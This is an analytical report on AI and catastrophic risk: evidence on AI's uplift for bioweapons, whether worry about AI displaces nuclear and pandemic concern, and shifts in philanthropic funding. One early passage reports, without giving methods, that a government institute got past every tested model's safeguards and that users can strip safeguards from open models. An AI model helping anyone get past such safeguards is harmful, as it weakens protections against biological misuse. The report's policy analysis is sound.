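On these estimates, AI multiplies the risk by five, and safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase. That reduction depends on the safeguards holding. The UK AI Security Institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, although this took ten minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Users can also cheaply strip the safeguards from openly available models, which in December 2025 were four to eight months behind the best models. If safeguards removed only half of the increase,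 the annual chance would be 0.9%, three times the starting figure.

The first part depends on forecasters whose accuracy has since been tested. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site result before it came out. The median guess was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, five times the actual figure. The virologists' median was 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 16% but still overestimated how much AI would help.

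After seeing the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change may be reasonable, since most of the risk they had in mind might come from laboratory accidents or skilled attackers, and a trial with beginners provides little evidence about either. They said their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without.

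The forecasts are a better guide to the direction of AI's effect on risk than to its size. The middle half of the first answers to Parry and colleagues ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. In the institute's earlier survey, most forecasters didn't expect AI to match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but models were already doing so at the time. One of the conditions attached to the 1.5% estimate had therefore been met, and the trial then found that passing such a test does not guarantee much practical help. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that there has been no AI-enabled attack, but this is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Even if the true risk were 1.5% a year, there would be about a 96% chance of three years without an epidemic.

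### False information in an outbreak

The fear that AI-made falsehoods will worsen an outbreak is largely an inference from COVID-19, when people wrote most of the falsehoods. Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent in the UK and USA*, showed false claims about vaccines to 6,000 adults and accurate information to 2,000 others. The false claims lowered the share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine by about six percentage points. That is a sizeable effect on stated intentions, measured just after people read the claims.

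Evidence about AI itself comes from experiments that measure belief. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023), Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani asked 697 people to judge short posts on subjects such as vaccines. Participants couldn't tell which posts AI had written, and they were a little more likely to believe a false post if it came from AI. Current models write far better than GPT-3. But the experiment didn't test whether posts changed people's decisions to isolate or get vaccinated, so it remains an assumption that more convincing posts would prolong an epidemic.

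More falsehoods may not do proportionally more harm. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated that sceptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged misinformation. Much of the unflagged content was accurate but alarming, such as news reports of a death after a vaccination, and far more people saw it. If reach matters more than supply, AI-generated text adds less harm than its volume suggests, unless AI also helps it spread.

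The evidence on how AI affects efforts to trace a biological agent to its source is even thinner. Tracing is already difficult without AI: the FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, and governments still dispute the origin of COVID-19. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, a report by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense predicts that AI could design agents that present tracing methods would miss. The commission also predicts that AI will improve those methods.

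### Measured gains for defence

AI has measurable but uneven benefits against disease, and some of the best evidence is for diagnosis. Qin and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2021) compared five AI systems with radiologists in reading the chest X-rays of almost 24,000 people in Dhaka for signs of tuberculosis, and all five systems did better. The World Health Organization recommended such software for tuberculosis screening the same year. However, doctors have X-rayed tuberculosis patients for a century, and there would be no such archive of images for a new pathogen.

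Google Flu Trends is a cautionary case for disease detection. It estimated the spread of influenza from web searches, faster than official reports could, but *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) showed that it had overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Today's methods are better, and TIME mentions a University of Florida algorithm for predicting which coronavirus variant may spread fastest. Such a prediction is useful only if health officials trust it enough to act early, and they lose that trust in a system with a record of false alarms.

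In 2022, South Korea's regulator approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on a protein that scientists had designed by computer. In a trial of about 4,000 adults, it produced roughly three times as many neutralising antibodies as AstraZeneca's vaccine. The designers relied mainly on physical modelling, before today's AI tools were available, so the vaccine is evidence for computational design in general. It also arrived a year and a half after the first COVID-19 vaccines.

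AI is now speeding up some of the laboratory work too. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made a standard DNA-copying procedure 79 times more efficient. But Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps less at the bench. Practical work may therefore slow defenders as much as attackers, although defenders' trained staff and equipment should let them gain more from each improvement. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

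### Hands or knowledge

Whether AI makes a biological catastrophe more likely depends largely on what stops untrained people from causing one now. A good enough model can supply knowledge they lack, but a chatbot can do much less to make up for a lack of hands-on skill.

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that most of the difficult steps are physical and that every step has to work. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance overall, so an unskilled person who gets help with a few of them is still almost certain to fail. The arithmetic is right, but if AI raised the chance of success on three of the seven steps to 80%, the overall chance would rise from about 0.8% to 3.2%. Almost everyone would still fail, but each attempt would be about four times as likely to succeed. The calculation also leaves out that people can repeat a failed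 step.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge", the know-how people acquire only by doing, is a single term for skills that vary widely in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic handling in days with supervision or weeks without. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years, but they argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require that skill. They work for SecureBio, which exists to prevent such misuse, and much of their evidence is that many students learn laboratory skills, though students have teachers and the people in the trial did not.

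The reanalysis of the trial partly supports both sides. Up to 41% of beginners with the right materials and method succeeded at a delicate step, so inexperience did not always prevent success. The rest failed even though, as far as the notebooks show, they had correct instructions. Only about one participant in 17 finished all three core tasks, which are only part of what an attacker would have to do.

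Repeating the trial with 2026 models would show whether uplift has grown, but a third group would be needed to show which barrier was responsible. All three groups would be beginners working with the same harmless virus. The first would have only the internet, the second would also have current AI, and the third would have correct written instructions and answers from an experienced virologist, but no hands-on help. If even the third group mostly failed, manual skill would be the limit, and better chatbots would add little. If the third group did well and the AI group lagged behind it, knowledge would be the limit, and the gap would show how much the models still lacked. If those two groups did equally well, and much better than the internet group, the models would already be supplying what a specialist could.

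A trial would need about 160 people in each group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 16.6%, which is close to the ten-point gain assumed in the lone-attacker estimate. At Active Site's cost per participant, it would cost roughly $6 million. Adding a fourth group, of people with a year or two of laboratory training, would cost about another $2 million. These people already have the practical skills and may lack only advice.

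## Evidence on whether worry about AI displaces other worries

Incident records and laboratory trials can help show whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely, but whether concern about AI takes attention from nuclear war and pandemics depends on how people worry. Psychologists have studied this mainly through climate change, another slow threat that competes for attention with more sudden ones.

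In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber developed the finite pool of worry hypothesis to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The hypothesis is that a new worry displaces old ones. If this is true of AI, a person frightened by Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 would worry a little less about nuclear war afterwards, even though nothing about nuclear weapons had changed.

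The rival hypothesis, *affect generalisation*, holds that fear of one risk increases fear of others. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper-style account of someone's death and then estimate how many people die from various causes. A sad story raised estimates for causes in general, including those unrelated to the story. On this view, a year of frightening news about AI should make people more afraid of nuclear war.

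Worry also differs from attention, meaning what people read, search for and discuss. Time spent reading about AI can't be spent reading about missiles, but people could hear less about nuclear war and still fear it just as much.

### COVID-19 and climate change

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether a sudden new worry displaces an older one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

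Attention to climate change, by contrast, fell during the pandemic. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic took hold to 0.064% in the following six months. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020), searches for climate change rose sharply after Greta Thunberg's speech to the UN in September 2019, but by the following summer searches on environmental issues had reached new lows.

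Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, also found that attention and worry changed differently in six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 became the main concern, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Those who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to be more supportive of climate policies, whatever their party. This correlation is only limited evidence that one worry increases another, since some people are more anxious than others about everything.

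Weber, who was on Sisco's team, and Lorraine Whitmarsh, who was on the other, had each reported earlier that the 2008 recession displaced concern about climate change. Those findings supported the finite pool hypothesis, so neither researcher had an obvious motive to find against it.

The hypothesis still has some support. As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, tweets about climate change contained less fear and anger. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites work showing that climate worry falls during armed conflicts, but calls the overall evidence mixed. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the recession, which would make it harder to dislodge. Fear of nuclear war is older and more familiar, so it might be equally hard to dislodge, though most people had stopped thinking about it much by the 2020s,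 and a fear people rarely think about may behave differently from an active one.

A drop in attention can matter even if worry holds steady. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the American government was less likely to help victims with the same needs when a big news event, such as the Olympics, drew attention away from the disaster.

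### Extinction headlines and AI's present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the experiments on AI that come closest to this question, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. In 2024 they recruited 10,800 different people online: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

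One group of participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, that presented AI as a threat to human survival. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

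The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance and applied a statistical correction, because with that many tests some results will look significant by chance.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
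| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe. The only result that suggests distraction is a fall of 0.42 in how much people in the second study thought present harms would matter. The larger third study did not reproduce this fall. Judging by its reported p-value, its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of roughly 0.15 on a ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect remains possible. The only change in views of present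 harms that remained statistically significant after the correction was an increase, which fits the idea that fear of one risk spreads to others.

Participants also rated present harms as more likely than extinction, and AI as more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that fears about alarmist coverage may be exaggerated. That is a reasonable conclusion about what people think just after seeing five headlines, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of three years of such coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas legislators with limited time have to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result counts against the simple claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms but leaves open what happens to regulators'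 agendas, funding and expertise.

The main limitation is that the reported results concern AI's own harms, not nuclear war or pandemics. No published experiment appears to test whether warnings about AI reduce concern about either. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important other societal issues were, but their article's main text does not report the results. Their data are public, so another researcher could check them quickly. If the issues included war or disease, the data would provide the first direct evidence.

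The result is hard to predict. Extinction by AI and biased AI both involve the same technology, so a reader who comes to distrust AI will easily fear both, and that fear may spread less to nuclear missiles. But a person who has just imagined the end of humanity may find it easier to imagine a nuclear war.

### After the warnings of 2023

Policymaking in the months after the Center for AI Safety's statement provides rougher evidence, again about AI's present harms. Talk of extinction did not crowd these harms out of President Biden's executive order on AI that October, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In the same months, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, however, gave more attention to extreme risks, which took up three of its four roundtables on risk. The organisers said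 existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with the other risks.

Online attention followed a similar pattern. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the spring of 2023, and several prominent critics of AI's present harms gained Twitter followers faster than before. After controlling for general interest in AI, more searches about extinction were associated with slightly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and slightly fewer for copyright.

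This is weak evidence, because interest in almost everything to do with AI was growing. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that the boom after ChatGPT also increased worry about extinction. The boom could hide a modest displacement, since a topic can lose some attention to extinction risk and still gain readers overall. The evidence is also not directly about nuclear weapons or disease, which got no boost in interest from ChatGPT.

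Fear of extinction from AI may also have been too limited to displace other worries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the statement and the summit. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Polls from before 2026 might therefore show no displacement only because few people were yet very worried about AI.

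### What Americans said they feared, 2022 to 2026

The best series of polls for this question is Chapman University's annual survey, which asks Americans how afraid they are of dozens of things. The table below gives the percentage who were afraid or very afraid in *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 8* (2022), which was conducted before ChatGPT came out, and in *Wave 10* (2024) and *Wave 11* (2025).

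| Fear | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia using nuclear weapons | 59.6 | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| North Korea using nuclear weapons | 50.6 | 55.0 | 49.8 |
| Iran using nuclear weapons | 47.0 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Biological warfare | 51.5 | 52.5 | 52.3 |
| A new pandemic or major epidemic | 42.4 | 41.2 | 45.2 |
| Average of the five | 50.2 | 51.4 | 49.8 |
| Computers (2022) or AI (2024, 2025) replacing workers | 27.6 | 46.8 | 49.2 |

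Fear of AI taking jobs appears to have nearly doubled, although part of the increase may come from a change in wording. The average of the five nuclear and biological fears barely changed. Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025) reports samples of 1,000 to 1,200 people and a margin of error of up to four points, so most of the changes in individual fears could be noise.

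Fear of Russian nuclear weapons shows the clearest decline, falling 5.9 points in three years. The Chapman team normally polls in spring, which in 2022 was a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and some of the alarm over the invasion would have faded regardless of what happened in AI. If worry about AI had been displacing other fears, fear of biological warfare and pandemics should have fallen too.

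In October 2026, news reports said that AI had entered Chapman's top ten fears for the first time. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026) reports that 51.9% feared AI harming the political process and 49.7% feared it harming the economy. Both questions were new, so we don't know how they would have ranked in 2025, and their appearance in the top ten is not evidence that fear rose.

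The 2026 figures for older fears are lower, but the pattern doesn't fit displacement well. Fear of corrupt officials fell by 8 points from 2025, fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill by 7.1, and fear of another world war by only 3.4. Worry about AI is unlikely to have made people less afraid for their relatives' health. A change in who answered the survey, or in the general mood, would more easily explain a drop in all three. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) places fear of Iran using nuclear weapons just above fear of AI replacing workers. The order was the reverse in 2025, before the United States went to war with Iran.

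Rankings exaggerate these changes. Biological warfare fell from tenth place in 2024 to twelfth in 2025, but the share of Americans who feared it barely changed, from 52.5% to 52.3%. A reader who compared only the published top tens could wrongly conclude that Americans had stopped worrying about it.

Other polls show expectations of war rising while AI became a bigger public concern. Világgazdaság's *Itt a sokkoló bizonyíték* (2026), a Hungarian report on a Politico and Public First poll, shows that the share of people who thought a world war likely within about five years rose between March 2025 and February 2026, from 38% to 46% in the United States, from 30% to 43% in Britain and from 32% to 43% in France. At least a third of people in those countries and Canada also thought it likely that someone would use a nuclear weapon within about five years. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global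 concern* covers another Public First survey, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third named AI among their top concerns for the next five years. That put AI ahead of geopolitical rivalry, though the headline list of worries still included war.

The format of a poll question can create the appearance of displacement or hide real displacement. Ipsos asks Americans to name their chief worry. In spring 2026, around the time of President Trump's ultimatum to Iran, the shares naming a third world war and economic collapse each rose by five points, while the share naming the collapse of American democracy fell by eight. Killer robots got 2%. When each person can name only one worry, a gain for one must be a loss for others, even if everyone is more frightened of everything. Chapman asks people to rate each fear separately, which is a better test of whether worry is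 finite because all the ratings can rise together.

None of these figures covers the alarm about AI in autumn 2026. Chapman conducted its survey in the spring, months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins and Coxon resigned. Its next survey, probably in spring 2027, should be the first in the series to show whether nuclear and pandemic fears fell after the risk of extinction from AI led the news.

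### The comparison with 1985

Chapman's top ten fears do not include nuclear weapons by name, but a world war is second, and fear of Iranian nuclear weapons is in the top 25. People arguing about AI sometimes say that nuclear war topped the public's concerns in 1985 and is missing from the list in 2026. The claim about 2026 holds only if the list is a top ten like Chapman's.

The first half can't come from the same source, because Chapman's survey began in 2014. Polls from the 1980s mostly asked different questions. Gallup, for example, asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, and in the middle of that decade the threat of war was often at or near the top of their answers. That question measures what comes to mind first, while Chapman's measures how frightened people say they are of a danger the survey has named. A fear can therefore fall a long way on Gallup's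 measure and hardly at all on Chapman's.

Even a perfect match between the two surveys would prove little about AI, because the Cold War ended between them and most public interest in nuclear weapons faded with it. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 52% of Americans thought nuclear war was more likely than ten years earlier, and 9% thought it was less likely.

### What it would take to show cause

A trend in nuclear fear does not show what the trend would have been without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the war with Iran would have raised fear of nuclear weapons by ten points, but alarm about AI reduced that increase by four. Pollsters would record a rise of six points and wrongly conclude that AI had displaced nothing. The opposite mistake is just as easy. If a ceasefire lowered nuclear fear in the same week that an AI company's report of a new incident raised worry about AI, the change would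 look like displacement.

An experiment avoids this by deciding at random who reads about AI. It could have four groups, each reading several news reports. The first group would read about extinction from AI, the second about AI in nuclear command, the third about an equally frightening but unrelated danger such as a supervolcano, and the fourth about something dull. Everyone would then rate their worry about nuclear war and pandemics, choose which of several articles to read next, and decide how much of a small sum of money to keep and how much to give to charities working on AI, nuclear weapons or disease. They need the option of keeping the money because otherwise every dollar for AI would have to come from one of the other causes, and the design would force a trade-off, as the Ipsos question does.

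If people who read about extinction then worried less about nuclear war than people who read something dull, worry would be finite, as the critics suppose. If reading about the supervolcano had the same effect, the effect would not be specific to AI. Readers' worry might also rise while their donations moved from nuclear charities to AI ones, a diversion that no existing poll could detect. The second group matters to campaigners such as those at Castel Gandolfo, who hope that talking about AI and nuclear weapons together wins attention for both.

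The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation (about a quarter of a point on a typical ten-point scale). Hoes and Gilardi recruited well over that number. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

Researchers could use news coverage to test attention on a larger scale. Eisensee and Strömberg's method works because the date of the Olympics is unrelated to when earthquakes happen. Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 was likewise unrelated to missiles or outbreaks, so researchers could count stories about nuclear weapons and pandemics in the weeks before and after it, then compare the counts with the coverage that the wars and outbreaks of those weeks would normally receive. One date is weak evidence, but researchers could repeat the test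 with several from 2026.

In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. They found that over the week the articles added Twitter discussion of each broad policy area equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume. The same design with articles about AI would show whether people wrote less about nuclear weapons in the weeks when the articles ran.

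## Evidence on funding and expertise

Grants are better documented than attention, so it should be easier to find out whether AI has diverted money from nuclear and biological work than whether it has diverted attention. If AI has diverted money, nuclear or biological funding should have fallen after AI funding rose, funders should give AI as a reason, and the same budgets or people should have moved to AI. These tests can mislead, because foundations don't always give their real reasons for leaving a field and no database lists the grants that donors decided not to make.

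### How far nuclear funding has fallen

The figures people quote come from the Peace and Security Funding Map. Candid, a non-profit that collects data on foundations, runs this online database with a group of funders. A 2022 forecasting question on Manifold, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists the map's totals for six years. The table compares them with two totals from the index that the same organisations publish.

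| Year | Funding Map | Published index |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million | |
| 2017 | $72.9 million | $48.1 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million | $37 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million | |
| 2020 | $33.5 million | |
| 2021 | $27.2 million | |

On the map's figures, funding fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, which probably overstates the decline. The 2018 peak is more than twice the index figure, which comes from Longley (2020), *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders*. One likely reason is that the map is updated continuously and, as Candid explains, includes US government grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger* cites the map as showing that nuclear issues received less than 1% of peace and security funding in 2021, compared with 11% in the 2017 figures of Candid's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019). If $27.2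 million was under 1%, the total must have exceeded $2.7 billion, about six times what foundations gave in 2017, which suggests that the map's wider coverage matters. The 2021 figure may also be too low, because it was copied within a year or so and many funders report late.

Private giving did fall, though by less. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put it at about $47 million a year before the largest recent departure of a funder. Todd (2023), in *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, estimated that it fell from $50 million to $30 million. For 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *How much philanthropic funding will go to nuclear issues in 2025?* (2022) is $17.6 million, based on only six forecasters.

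### Why MacArthur left

The funder that left was the MacArthur Foundation, which gave an average of about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, roughly a third of Toma's total for private funding. Kalionzes and Schlater, who worked on the programme, write in *A year of critical work and tough calls* that the foundation decided at the end of 2020 to stop. It announced the decision in February 2021, spent about $30 million more on a final round of grants, and made its last payments at the end of 2023.

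The MacArthur Foundation gives its reason in *Nuclear Challenges*. In 2015 it made nuclear weapons one of its "big bets", time-limited programmes with an ambitious goal, in this case to eliminate stockpiles of weapons-usable material. Outside evaluators reported in 2020 that the grants had produced credible policy ideas and kept diplomatic channels open, but they saw no "line-of-sight" to a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025 or to a treaty on weapons material by 2030.

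Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, which MacArthur had funded, thought this was the wrong test. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he argued that big problems need constant management, and that each year without a nuclear explosion is a success for the people who pay for that work. He also wrote that MacArthur's new leaders felt they had to choose between nuclear arms control and other dangers to the public, and that their next big bet would be homelessness. If he is right, homelessness rather than AI displaced nuclear weapons at MacArthur.

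The timing also suggests that AI did not draw MacArthur away from nuclear work, since the foundation decided to leave the field nearly two years before ChatGPT came out and more than two years before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Some donors were already funding AI safety research, but MacArthur did not join them. Its closing grants went to diversity in the nuclear field, new thinking about deterrence, the security risks of nuclear power, and the field's core organisations. MacArthur did help launch Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition of foundations, in October 2025, but the gap of almost five years makes it unlikely that it moved its nuclear budget to AI.

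Nuclear funders had been leaving for decades before AI safety received serious money. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Cold War was ending, some funders thought arms control had stalled, and others turned to terrorism and civil wars. Persbo and Seyle work for PAX sapiens, which funds nuclear work and wants other funders to join it, but the count comes from a former MacArthur Foundation vice president.

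### The replacement that never came

The best evidence for crowding out concerns planned nuclear funding that never arrived. Todd, who co-founded the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a plan by the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to spend about $10 million a year on nuclear work. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, would have directed the grants and had already hired Carl Robichaud, who used to run Carnegie Corporation's nuclear grants. After FTX collapsed, Longview had only about $500,000 to spend on nuclear policy in 2023.

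Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, could have stepped in. Todd writes that it instead raised its bar for grants and chose to focus on AI safety and biosecurity over nuclear weapons, though this is not Open Philanthropy's own account. It did not close a nuclear programme to pay for an AI one. Ten million dollars would have been a third of Todd's total for the nuclear field, but only 6% of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in 2024, so a funding choice with little effect on AI safety could do real damage to the nuclear field.

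The Future Fund complicates the claim that AI risk diverts money from nuclear risk. It paid for AI safety research, but its donors' interest in catastrophic risks was also about to bring new money to nuclear work when a fraud stopped the funding.

Toma predicted in 2022 that MacArthur's exit would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Evidence on whether this happened is thin. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) included interviews with 68 people. Nearly half of the ten core organisations had found some replacement money, and most were worried about the future. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The evaluators did not report in their summary where these people went.

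People have also moved from AI to nuclear work. Matthew Gentzel, who manages Longview's nuclear fund with Robichaud, previously did policy research at OpenAI and worked for the American government's commission on AI.

### New grants, and what they pay for

Carnegie Corporation is now the largest private funder of nuclear security. In April 2025 it started a consortium with Founders Pledge, Longview, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor, which together offered up to $10.2 million. In Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025), its president, Louise Richardson, says she hopes to attract funders who work on emerging technologies. Carnegie was trying to use worry about AI to bring money back to nuclear work.

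The first round of grants from the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers drew nearly 500 applications. According to Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), 12 projects shared $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* values the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the consortium could fund about 8% of that amount. Longview, which also funds AI safety, helped pay for ten of the 12 projects. None of the 12 titles mentions AI, and the projects cover subjects such as nuclear weapons in orbit, China's stocks of weapons material and crisis channels between rivals. This is fairly good evidence that concern about AI risk complements work on nuclear risk, because a donor drawn to catastrophic risks in general is paying for ordinary nuclear research.

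Few of Carnegie Corporation's recent nuclear grants are specifically about AI. Its *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) lists seven grants on new technologies. One, for $500,000, is specifically about AI. Four, totaling $2 million, cover emerging technologies in general, and two concern space. Its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists 20 grants, which include Carnegie's share of the consortium's awards, about $3 million. One of the 20, for $400,000, trains people in both AI and nuclear policy. Another uses AI as a tool to simulate how conflicts escalate.

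Grants explicitly about AI therefore total about $0.9 million of the $11.4 million, or 8%. Adding the four general technology grants raises the share to 25%. Carnegie gave around $8 million to nuclear work in 2020, or about $10 million at late-2025 prices. If only the 8% counts as AI, funding for other nuclear work has grown slightly faster than inflation. If the 25% counts, that funding has fallen in real terms to about $8.5 million, and AI may have displaced some of it. The two rounds came within four months of each other and may not match a full year's giving, so neither result is firm.

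As in biosecurity, the categories overlap. A study of whether AI could find hidden submarines is about nuclear stability, and someone who cared only about nuclear war might well fund it. It is relabelling only if the funder would otherwise have backed something more useful for preventing nuclear war. The training programme raises the same question about people. *On the Ground in Silicon Valley* (Mishra, 2026) describes the five days the programme's first participants spent in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2026. Some may return to nuclear policy with a better grasp of AI, and others may move to AI work.

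The AI Frontiers commentary names ten funders of research on AI and nuclear war: the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy and Defense departments, Anthropic, MacArthur, Carnegie, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, RAND and the Smith Richardson Foundation. Money from Anthropic or the Future of Life Institute would probably not have gone to arms control otherwise, so it adds to total funding. Carnegie and MacArthur have long funded nuclear work, so their grants could be existing nuclear funding under a new label. The commentary gives no sum or date for any of the ten, so readers cannot tell how much of the money is new.

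Among the old nuclear funders, Hewlett looks most like one that has switched to AI and other technologies, but it had stopped running its own nuclear initiative years before the new funding. N Square's *After Eight* lists Hewlett, MacArthur and Carnegie among the five funders that started N Square, a project to find new approaches to nuclear problems. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, without mentioning nuclear weapons. That is $20 million a year, two-thirds of Todd's estimate for the entire nuclear field. Hewlett presents the money as a continuation of its ten-year cybersecurity programme.

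### Biosecurity grew alongside AI safety

The record for biosecurity is different. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives Coefficient Giving's commitments in both fields, and the table compares them with the estimate for nuclear work.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
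| Biosecurity, Coefficient Giving | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| Nuclear, all private funders | about $30 million (estimate for 2023) | no total | no total |

Funding for Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity programmes slightly more than doubled in 2025. Biosecurity funding would need to reach roughly $180 million in 2026 to keep its proportion to AI safety. The increase for AI didn't require cuts elsewhere, since Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving rose by more than half that year. There is therefore no sign that the largest known donor to AI safety diverted money from biosecurity. However, the figures start in 2024, so they don't cover 2022 and 2023, when interest in AI first surged. They also don't separate biosecurity money spent on defences against any outbreak, such as masks and disease monitoring, from money spent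 on keeping chatbots from helping attackers.

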